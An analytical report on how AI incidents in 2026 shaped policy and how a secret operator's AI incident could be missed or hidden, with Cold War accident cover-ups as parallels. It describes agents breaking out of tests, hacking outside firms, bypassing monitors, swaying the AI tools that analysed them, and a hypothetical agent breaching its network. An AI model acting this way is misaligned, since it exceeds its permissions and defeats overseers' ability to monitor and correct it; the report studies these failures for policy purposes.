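Secrecy probably reduces the chance of a backlash against AI development more than it reduces the chance of other responses to an incident. In July people were angry with OpenAI, which had built the models and lost control of them. If a stolen model had done the same thing, much of the anger would have gone to the thief, or to the state behind the theft. The obvious demands would be for better security and perhaps faster progress, to stay ahead of the thief. American politicians already talk about theft this way. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), Senator Jim Banks supports new security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers because adversaries are trying to steal American technology and he wants to keep "America's critical AI advantage".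 A stolen model's misbehaviour might therefore be a poor warning even if every detail became public.

There might also be no suitable policy to adopt. Most of the bills before Congress in 2026 put duties on known developers, and a thief would ignore those duties. The incident could still be a reason to regulate developers, but someone would have to explain why a thief's loss of control means that a law-abiding company could lose control too.

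### What happened before and after July 2026

Several earlier incidents became public and had little effect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations (*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, 2026). The story made front pages, but Congress's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The press gave much less coverage to an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT between December and February to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.

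Those were cases of people misusing AI. A closer parallel to the July incident came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had broken out of its test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. Anthropic described this deep in a 244-page document, and hardly anyone in politics reacted. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incident had more effect partly because the companies stressed its importance. It also had a victim that had already complained in public, and the models had found a previously unknown software weakness. Whatever the explanation, disclosing the April incident was not enough to get a political reaction. If outsiders exposed a secret operator's incident, they would have to persuade people that it mattered without help from the company that knew most about it.

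After July the companies made some expensive changes. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. In August OpenAI delayed releasing Astra, though it was worried about hackers using the model as well as about the model misbehaving. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and matched Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 25 September, during a month of disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

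A company could make such changes after an incident it kept private. But the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is true, knowing about the problem privately was not enough to make the company act, and public embarrassment, which a secret operator would not face, probably contributed to the later pauses.

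More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if it became too fast. The letter is harder to connect to the incident because The Philadelphia Inquirer dates it only to July, and the employees may have written it before OpenAI admitted responsibility on the 21st.

Politicians reacted quickly too. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned Altman to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. More than 50 public interest groups asked Congress to investigate. Still, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the month's biggest tech policy story was Meta's agreement to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had harmed children.

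The reaction grew in the autumn. Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. On 29 September President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. An October Reuters/Ipsos poll nevertheless found that most voters thought Trump and Congress did not take AI risks seriously, according to Marketplace's *Trump names his new AI task force the "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In Australia, where OpenAI's agents had accessed government data, a parliamentary committee questioned a company executive, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026).

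### Was it the incidents?

Much of the AI policy work that continued after the incidents had started before them, so the incidents can't be credited with all of it. Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the intrusion, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a House bill of this kind the same day. Illinois's SB 315 was also under way before July. The table separates work that had already begun from work that came later.

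| Response | Already under way before 21 July | After 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced on 25 June | CNAS recommended it six days after OpenAI's admission |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI safety | Introduced in June | Its Democratic co-author began revising it, partly to expand incident reporting |
| Voluntary federal review of models before release | Executive order of 2 June | White House reportedly completed the framework in August |
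| Senate bill S. 5601 | Its notification scheme grew out of a June bill | Introduced on 29 September |
| California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors | Both bills introduced in 2025 | Signed in September |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Under way before OpenAI's admission, according to Axios | October subpoenas asked for documents on the incidents |
| Letters from Congress and state attorneys general | Nothing known | Sent on 3 August about the intrusion |
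| White House accord | Government already favoured voluntary measures | Signed on 29 September |
| White House demand that developers disclose incidents immediately | Nothing known | Followed Anthropic's October disclosures |

The clearest effects of the incidents are the letters, the subpoenas for documents about them and the White House's demand for disclosure, because these refer to the incidents or followed within days. The White House made its demand after Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form had found a real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about a week, federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies must have started writing these before Anthropic's announcement, because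 they could hardly have done all the work in that time.

Congress, however, had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by 1 December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. The parties did move somewhat closer. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of an important House committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

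Companies also used the policy window to promote their own proposals, much as Birkland would have predicted. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider parts of the draft.

An exit poll from the November midterm elections can't show how many voters cared about misbehaving agents, because the question combined AI with data centres. In the poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because of their electricity and water use. Democrats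 won both houses, but Trump can still veto their bills.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members had joined a new cross-party group on AI safety. The group plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond, which suggests that politicians now expect more incidents. It could respond to an incident involving a covertly run model only if someone told it about the incident.

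The evidence that policy changes require public incidents is mixed. Legislators wrote serious proposals without the July intrusion, and the intrusion did not get them passed. But it's hard to believe that OpenAI would have paused training, or that 15 Republican attorneys general would have written to the company, if the public had known only about test results.

### Would people recognise a warning?

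In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern argues that waiting for a warning shot is confused, because calling an incident a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that a company can easily fix. People who say they will worry once they see a warning shot have therefore not said what would convince them.

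Defining a warning shot by the evidence it provides, as in the opening section, avoids the circularity, but it doesn't answer Gwern's more practical point that people often find near misses reassuring. After several pass without disaster, people conclude that the danger was exaggerated and take more risks. OpenAI's conduct before the intrusion fits this pattern well, since the company resumed testing despite several earlier signs of trouble. Outsiders drew more alarming conclusions from the intrusion than OpenAI had drawn from the earlier signs. A secret programme would have no outsiders to disagree, and the people interpreting each near miss would be the ones who wanted the work to continue.

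Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, expects confusion even when an incident happens in public. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds. She thinks an incident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it. ChatGPT alarmed her, though it had harmed nobody, because she had thought for years about what a talking computer would imply.

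Some readers of Elmore's argument replied that crises do create opportunities to change policy, and that people can prepare for them. Elmore largely agreed, since her main complaint is about activists who hope for a disaster instead of persuading people themselves. The Hugging Face case went better than her hospital example, mainly because OpenAI soon corrected the likely misunderstanding. If a secret operator had run those agents, people would have been confused much as she described.

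She also fears that people will get used to incidents, but so far the opposite seems to have happened. A few unprocessed visa applications in October drew a White House response that Mythos's escape in April had not. The approaching election may explain part of the difference, but politicians also seem to have learned from the July incident what to look for. Officials who have seen one clear case should also be quicker to suspect AI in an unclear one, which would help with secret operators.

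Kokotajlo doubted that many systems would be capable enough to frighten people and still likely to fail. The most plausible exception he could think of was a system that tried to escape despite poor odds because it had little to gain by waiting, and he gave that about a 5 per cent chance. OpenAI's agents caused alarm in a way his account does not cover. They were trying to pass a test, so they had no reason to wait until they could take over the world. They were capable enough to break into a company but not careful enough to avoid detection.

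That doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because he was asking what would convince most sceptics that AI threatens humanity, and nobody has shown that the events of 2026 did. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that when a fairly weak AI causes a disaster, people may fix the weak AI and carry on towards superintelligence. Some of the 2026 responses, such as better barriers around tests, seem to fit that pattern. Others went further. For example, a September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place, but it has not passed.

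How much a single secret incident matters depends partly on how common alarming but unsuccessful systems are. If they are as rare as Kokotajlo thought, hiding one failure could remove a large share of the public's warning. If they are as common as Manifold's 59 incidents in 15 months suggest, a secret operator could hide several with little effect on what the public knows, unless the hidden ones were of a different kind.

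## How could a secret operator's AI incident be missed, hidden, denied or blamed on someone else?

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a stolen frontier model in a secret programme. Its staff ask an AI agent to explain how an industrial pump's control software works, using only the files on the programme's network. The files are incomplete, so the agent takes control of one of the programme's servers to reach the internet and hacks the foreign company that makes the pump. It copies the missing documents and submits its finished report. Nobody asked for the break-in, and the agency's leaders would have forbidden it because it could expose the programme.

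This incident is invented, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents did something similar at each step. The truth could come out if someone in the programme noticed what happened and passed it on until a person with authority disclosed it, or if the pump company discovered the break-in and investigators worked out the rest. Both routes require several people to act correctly, and a single mistake could leave the public blaming hackers or unaware that anything happened.

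### Would the agency notice?

The agent's report looks like good work. To find out where the documents came from, someone would have to read the agent's log, or a monitoring tool would have to raise an alert. These checks can fail even at the company that built the model. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking for two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble in that time but didn't work out what they meant together. One reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that OpenAI tests several advanced models at once, which produces so much monitoring data that a single misbehaving agent is hard to pick out.

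The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found that nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time in any of the incidents it compared, which occurred at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In December, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued that the ability to detect a loss of control still lagged behind what the models could do.

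An agency with a stolen copy would find incidents harder to detect, because the tools that watch a model are separate from its weights. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI switched off its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, for the July test. The models ran well without them. A thief who took only the weights would therefore have a working model but no classifiers, alerts or staff who had learned which alerts matter.

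The agency that stole the model would also know less about it than the developer does. OpenAI could see that earlier models had given up at the same obstacle in the sandbox, so it had some basis for judging how persistent the new ones were. The agency would have only one model and nothing to compare it with, unless it had also stolen the developer's test records.

A secret operator could build its own monitoring, perhaps by having a second copy of the stolen model read the first one's logs. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion used similar models to analyse the agents' transcripts, and The Indian Express reports that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the analysis "very credulous".

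Still, an intelligence agency might be more careful than a company. It has experience of isolating networks, it may suspect that the developer tampered with the copy, and it might run a few dozen agents where OpenAI ran more than a thousand. The agency could well stop the agent at the server, before it reached the pump company.

### What happens to the report inside the programme?

An analyst who does read the log learns that a tool her superiors value broke its rules, and perhaps that her own careless setup allowed it. If the stolen documents are useful, her superiors may even count the incident as a success.

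She may also not see why the incident matters. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi quotes the entrepreneur Flo Crivello, who wonders whether Chinese developers are having similar incidents, laughing them off and concluding that they need to improve their training. Crivello has no evidence that this is happening. But in any country, people who have never thought about losing control of an AI could easily record such an incident as an ordinary software fault.

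Senior people may not act on a problem that is reported to them. OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about model testing before the July intrusion. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that outside researchers who had found security holes at OpenAI said the company at first disregarded them too. Both groups could later talk to the New York Times. The analyst would risk prison if she did, and outside researchers wouldn't know that the programme existed, so they couldn't warn it.

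If the report does reach the top, officials may classify it because it describes a stolen model, a secret programme and the agency's interest in foreign pumps, all of which were already secret. They may never discuss whether to hide an AI accident. The agency can still learn from the incident, and might repair the server or even stop using the model. But developers elsewhere learn nothing from it, even though they may be about to make the same mistake.

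### Damage that stays inside the operator's systems

The agent harmed the agency by taking over the server, and it also harmed the pump company. CNAS paraphrases Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, as saying that companies face stronger pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while those contained within a lab's own systems can stay hidden. An outside victim has its own records and can call the police, publish what it knows and contradict the operator's account. If the agent had gone no further than the server, the agency would have held all the evidence.

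OpenAI's past conduct mostly fits Greenblatt's distinction between incidents that affect outsiders and those that don't. In April 2023 a hacker got into an employee discussion forum, and executives decided not to announce it because the hacker had not accessed information about customers or partners, according to The Blaze, which drew on reporting by the New York Times. The company later drew a similar line for incidents involving its models. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to be covered in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, which called for quick disclosure. The German wiki incident fits the distinction less well, because the wiki belonged to a third party and OpenAI still kept quiet. Apparently it also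 mattered whether an incident looked like a conventional security breach.

There could be very many hidden internal incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), relaying an Axios story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. Many of these cases may be trivial, so the figure is not comparable with Manifold's 59 public incidents.

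Incidents that affect only the operator needn't be less serious than those that reach outsiders. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that began with taking over the AI company itself (NPR, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). On that view, what the agents did inside OpenAI was at least as alarming as what they did to Hugging Face. Transformer describes a less noticeable danger, in which a model that helps with AI research falsifies some numbers or steers researchers towards dead ends. Researchers would struggle to catch this because they don't know the right answers in advance. If a secret programme used its stolen model to develop better ones, such sabotage could go on for a long time without affecting anyone outside.

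A third party can also stay silent. According to thezvi's *What Also Happened*, in September OpenAI notified dozens of organisations affected by its models, but it published only anonymised summaries and left the organisations to decide whether to say more. The pump company would receive no such notice and would have to discover the break-in itself.

### Four questions about attribution

If the pump company does notice that someone has copied its documents, its investigators must work out whether an AI did it, which model it was, who ran it, and whether the operator intended the break-in. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the next. Many people can run the same model once its weights are outside the developer's control, and knowing who ran it doesn't reveal what they told it to do.

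Investigators may never ask whether an AI was responsible, because companies are used to human hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim, since it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defences. An agent may also pose as a person. In one of the British tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who spotted the attempt and refused the code. People have used fake accounts this way for years, so a maintainer could foil such an attack without suspecting an AI, and the agency running the agent would have nothing to deny.

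Victims can have reasons to prefer one account of an incident to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that Hugging Face presented the break-in it suffered as a triumph for openly published models, which are good for its business. A pump company with weak passwords might prefer to tell its customers that a foreign state's best hackers had targeted it.

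The table shows what people would probably make of the invented incident if the investigation stopped after each answer.

| What investigators have established | The likely story | What people would want done |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke in | Hackers robbed a pump company | Better defences at companies |
| It was an AI | Hackers are now using AI agents | Better defences, and limits on who can use such models |
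| It was a particular stolen model | A thief is misusing the model | Better protection of weights |
| The agency ran it | A foreign state is spying with stolen AI | Sanctions or retaliation |
| The agency had not intended the break-in | A state lost control of an AI agent | More caution in running and building such models |

Only the last row is a warning about misaligned behaviour. In the row above it, investigators correctly identify the model and its operator, but the public learns only about theft and espionage.

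### How could anyone tell that it was an accident?

The pump company's logs can show what the agent did, but not what its operator had asked for. The agency has that evidence in the agent's instructions and the record of how it carried them out. Even after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the July attack, Fortune (2026) still listed the task OpenAI had set its models among the undisclosed details. Arnold and Llerena want to know the instructions and incentives in such cases because these affect how worrying the behaviour is. A break-in under heavy pressure to succeed is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary use than a break-in without such pressure.

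An operator can also intend an incident to different degrees. The agency might have ordered the break-in, asked for the documents and left the method to the agent, or, as in the example, told the agent to use only local files. To the pump company, the break-in might look the same in all three cases. Even with every log, it would be hard to say whether the agency intended the break-in in the second case. The computer scientist Cal Newport did not consider the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion rogue, because OpenAI had set up a system to hack things and it did. He blamed the company's sloppiness.

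If an intelligence agency's AI agent stole documents, analysts would have good reason to assume that the agency had ordered the theft. The agency exists to obtain secrets, it presumably has a history of hacking, and it could use the documents. An agent's conduct may sometimes suggest that it acted without orders, as the agents' messages on the German wiki did. But if an agent leaves no such messages and steals something its operator would want, analysts have little reason to suspect an accident.

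Even complete logs might not show what the AI agents were trying to do. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the July investigation, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because he relied so heavily on AI tools to read the very long transcripts. He mainly concluded that good methods for understanding the aims of a large group of agents don't yet exist. If the agency had kept no logs, even its own director might be unable to find out what happened.

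### When a state calls an attack an accident

A state caught ordering a break-in could also make the opposite claim, that its AI had acted alone. No state seems to have tried this yet, but critics already accuse companies of using AI as an excuse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls talk of the models' autonomy a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI absolve itself of responsibility. Experts quoted by GovTech warn of a loophole in liability. These critics accuse OpenAI of carelessness, not of ordering the attack. A state would have more to gain from the excuse, because governments generally respond less harshly to an accident than to a deliberate attack.

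False claims that an attack was an accident would make true ones harder to believe. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that investigators trace 100 AI break-ins to states, and that ten were accidents and 90 were ordered. If states admit half of the accidents and call a fifth of the ordered attacks accidents, they make five true claims and 18 false ones, so only 22 per cent of the claims are true. If they lied about only one ordered attack in 20, a little over half of the claims would be true. A modest rate of lying can therefore produce far more false claims than true ones when ordered attacks are much more common than accidents. A state that had a real accident would then have less reason to admit it, since few people would believe it.

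An operator can make an admission more credible by accepting a loss that a liar would be unwilling to accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused training after the July attack. Astral Codex Ten counts this against the theory that OpenAI had used the incident as marketing, because a pause delays products and costs money, though it concedes that the company might have needed to stop anyway. OpenAI also let outsiders read its transcripts, but thezvi found that many people still thought the incident was a marketing stunt. The agency could show its logs too, but they would expose the programme and prove that it was using a stolen model, and a suspicious government might think the agency had forged them.

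### What would the agency gain by staying silent?

A company can benefit from admitting an incident. Goswami (2026) argues in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending* that transparency helps a company with investors and the public. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes from OpenAI's firings in October that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

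The agency has no investors or customers to reassure. If it admitted the break-in, it would also admit the theft of the model, reveal what it had been researching and give rivals some idea of its abilities. It might face sanctions or retaliation for a break-in that nobody had connected with it. The agency is much better off staying silent as long as the pump company blames criminals.

That could change if investigators traced the break-in to the agency. The pump company's government might then assume that someone had ordered it and retaliate, so the agency might be safer admitting that it was an accident. It would have more reason to do so if the damage was severe, for instance if the agent had shut down the pumps at a city's waterworks. It might also need the victim's help if the agent was still active in the company's systems and the agency could not stop it. Even then, it could tell the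 other government privately. The agency would have the least reason to disclose a minor break-in that nobody had traced, and many potential warning shots would be like that.

Better rules could change these incentives for companies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that lawmakers should expand the existing transparency laws so the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports anonymously, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. Neither measure would affect a foreign agency that denies having the model.

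The agency's own government could still appoint an inspector with full clearance, whom staff could approach without going through their superiors. The inspector might never tell the public anything, but the analyst could take her log to someone other than the people who wanted the pump report. The inspector could also require the programme to keep its logs, which the agency would need if it had to convince another government that the break-in was an accident.

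## What happened when earlier secret programmes had accidents?

States have hidden serious accidents before, and historians know how the truth about some of them came out. Three of the best-documented cases happened at military sites: an explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant and a fire at a British one, both in 1957, and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory in 1979. Two more are the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, a civilian power station, and a radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 2017, which no government has admitted causing. In each case officials denied the accident, gave a false or incomplete account of it, or at first said nothing, so outsiders had to find out some of the facts themselves.

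### Two accidents in the autumn of 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its cooling system had failed and nobody had noticed, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 account on the Environment & Society Portal. The local press mistook the strange colours in the sky for polar lights. Within days officials were making farmers slaughter their livestock and bury their crops. They moved out more than 11,000 people and demolished over 20 villages without public explanation.

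The accident takes its name from the nearby town of Kyshtym. A report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency found no immediate casualties, but some people received large doses of radiation. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays in the worst-hit villages, which the authorities evacuated within ten days. In villages they did not evacuate, the estimated lifetime dose was under 50 milligrays.

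Eleven days after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its own weapons. The authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. The British government could hardly deny an accident that had stopped farmers across a district from selling their milk, and within five days it had announced an inquiry under the physicist William Penney. The environmental group Bellona reports that the first official estimate of the health effects, in 1982, attributed 32 deaths and at least 260 cases of cancer to the fire.

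The British government kept the report of its inquiry into the 1957 Windscale accident secret until January 1988, according to the introduction to the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. The committee had interviewed 37 people and finished on 26 October 1957. On 8 November, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. He published only a "less technical version". Papers released 30 years later showed that he had ordered a rewrite because members of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, were worried about the findings. Officials had also tried to get back every copy of the original, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*.

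The Authority's secretary said in 1988 that the main concern had been how full disclosure would look to the Americans, on whom Britain depended for nuclear cooperation. This explanation is slightly odd, because a visiting American team had received information from the original report that the British public had not.

People still dispute how much the government concealed. A minister told Parliament that the released papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). He had a point about the fallout, since the Authority's own scientists had mentioned the release of radioactive polonium in two 1958 papers (Hansard). But few members of the public would have read those papers, which were no substitute for the original report.

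Macmillan did set up three committees to study the technical lessons of the accident and correct failings in the Authority's organisation. When an MP asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. A secret AI programme would have much the same difficulty, because almost everyone who knew its model well would be on its staff.

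### How ecologists gave Kyshtym away

Rumours of the Soviet accident soon reached the West. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident", which it linked to Soviet weapons tests. But the story did not attract wide attention until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people.

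*An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) describes how Medvedev gathered his evidence. He reasoned that Soviet scientists would take the chance to study such a large contaminated area and would publish what they found, so he searched ordinary Soviet journals for research on radioactivity in wild plants and animals. He inferred from the species in these papers where the researchers had worked, and concluded that a contaminated area of probably more than 1,000 square miles lay east of Kyshtym. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and reached the same conclusion in 1979.

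Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who later emigrated to Israel, supported them with an eyewitness account. He had driven through the area in 1960 and remembered a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and a landscape where only the chimneys of destroyed houses were standing.

These clues showed that something had contaminated the land, but not what. Soran and Stillman, who worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, accepted that the contaminated area existed but rejected Medvedev's explanation. They assumed Mayak had worked much like Hanford, the American plutonium site, and tried to explain the damage with contaminated cooling water, acid rain from a smokestack and poor waste disposal. They thought wind or a chemical explosion might also have spread material from a dried-out waste pond. They considered a series of fairly minor incidents, exaggerated by rumour,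 more likely than one disaster.

Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) points out that Soviet files that became available after 1991 showed Medvedev had been much closer to the truth. He seems to have been wrong about the hundreds of deaths, however. The Los Alamos theory was not absurd, because radioactive sediment did blow away from a partly dried-out lake at Mayak in 1967, in a smaller and less well-known accident.

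The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989, almost 32 years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that the official news agency, Tass, put the release at 2 million curies of radioactivity, compared with 50 million at Chernobyl. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) gives the same estimate in modern units. Tass said the accident had stayed secret because the plant was military.

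### What did the CIA know about Kyshtym?

American intelligence had heard of the accident long before Medvedev wrote about it. A CIA field report from March 1959 describes an unspecified accident at a nuclear plant near Kyshtym in the winter of 1957. According to the report, food shops in a nearby town had closed, and residents were angry with leading citizens who wore radiation counters that other people couldn't get. In a 1961 report, another source described an explosion at the plant in March 1958 but could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces both reports.

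Unless documents that remain secret show otherwise, the CIA knew that there had been a serious accident but misjudged its cause. In October 1978 a secret CIA memo to the agency's director, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), still called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of what had happened by 1960, but the released papers suggest that it was less clear than that.

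The agency's nuclear advisers had suggested publishing an account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo recommended against it, because nobody was pressing for the information and the CIA might get drawn into the American debate about nuclear power and radioactive waste. Rabl argues that the agency had long kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. The memo shows that domestic politics mattered in 1978, but not why officials had said nothing around 1960. They may also have wanted to protect their informants. When the CIA released 11 of its documents to an American campaign group in November 1977, it withheld 15 others entirely and cited the protection of intelligence sources as one reason for removing passages from those it released.

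In January 1978 the US Department of Energy told a congressman that it had been unable to conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. The department was responsible for storing American waste, so it had good reason to learn from a Soviet tank that had blown up when its cooling failed, but it also had an obvious interest in believing that such an accident couldn't happen. Similarly, a rumour of an accident in a secret AI programme might not persuade other developers who thought that kind of accident impossible.

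### Mapping the Sverdlovsk victims against the wind

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit such a leak without raising questions about an illegal programme. The operator of a stolen AI model would be in a similar position, since reporting an accident could expose the theft.

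The meat story was convincing partly because sheep and cattle south of the city really had died of anthrax. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, and the biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible, although they wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also asked relatives where the victims had lived and worked. This gave them details of 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

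They then mapped where 66 of these patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Some patients lived and worked in other districts, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that week. The classes had begun on Monday 2 April.

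This helped to date the leak. The reservists could not have breathed in the spores there before 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, and at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illness. The villages where animals had died lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The leak had therefore infected the livestock too, and they were not the source of the human outbreak.

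Meselson and colleagues established where the spores came from and when they escaped, but not what had gone wrong. A former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, was quoted in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. The head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee still said he doubted it.

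American agencies had evidently been right about the laboratory, but they were accusing a rival and could not prove their claim. A government that accused another of losing control of a stolen AI model might be disbelieved for the same reasons.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government could not keep the accident secret for even a week. Tass later reported 31 deaths from the explosion and fire. According to *CIA Chernobyl Files*, a 2011 United Nations report estimated that the disaster had caused thyroid cancer in 7,000 children, 15 of whom had died.

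The outside world first learned of the accident from radioactive contamination in Sweden, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*. A reactor produces many radioactive substances, which decay at different rates, so their proportions in a sample help scientists tell what kind of source released them and how long ago. Weather records can show where the air came from. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated when the accident had happened and used measurements from across Europe to work out the chemical conditions inside the damaged reactor.

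The accident also prompted an honest discussion inside the Soviet government. A report by Boris Shcherbina, a senior official, described shortcuts throughout the nuclear power industry that had led to many smaller accidents. He wanted to stop building Chernobyl-type reactors. Those smaller accidents had been warning shots within the industry, but they had not prevented the disaster.

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. It came into force a month later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A state that has joined must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. The IAEA passes the warning on. The state must then supply the information that other countries need to protect people, such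 as the amount of radioactive material released and the weather forecast.

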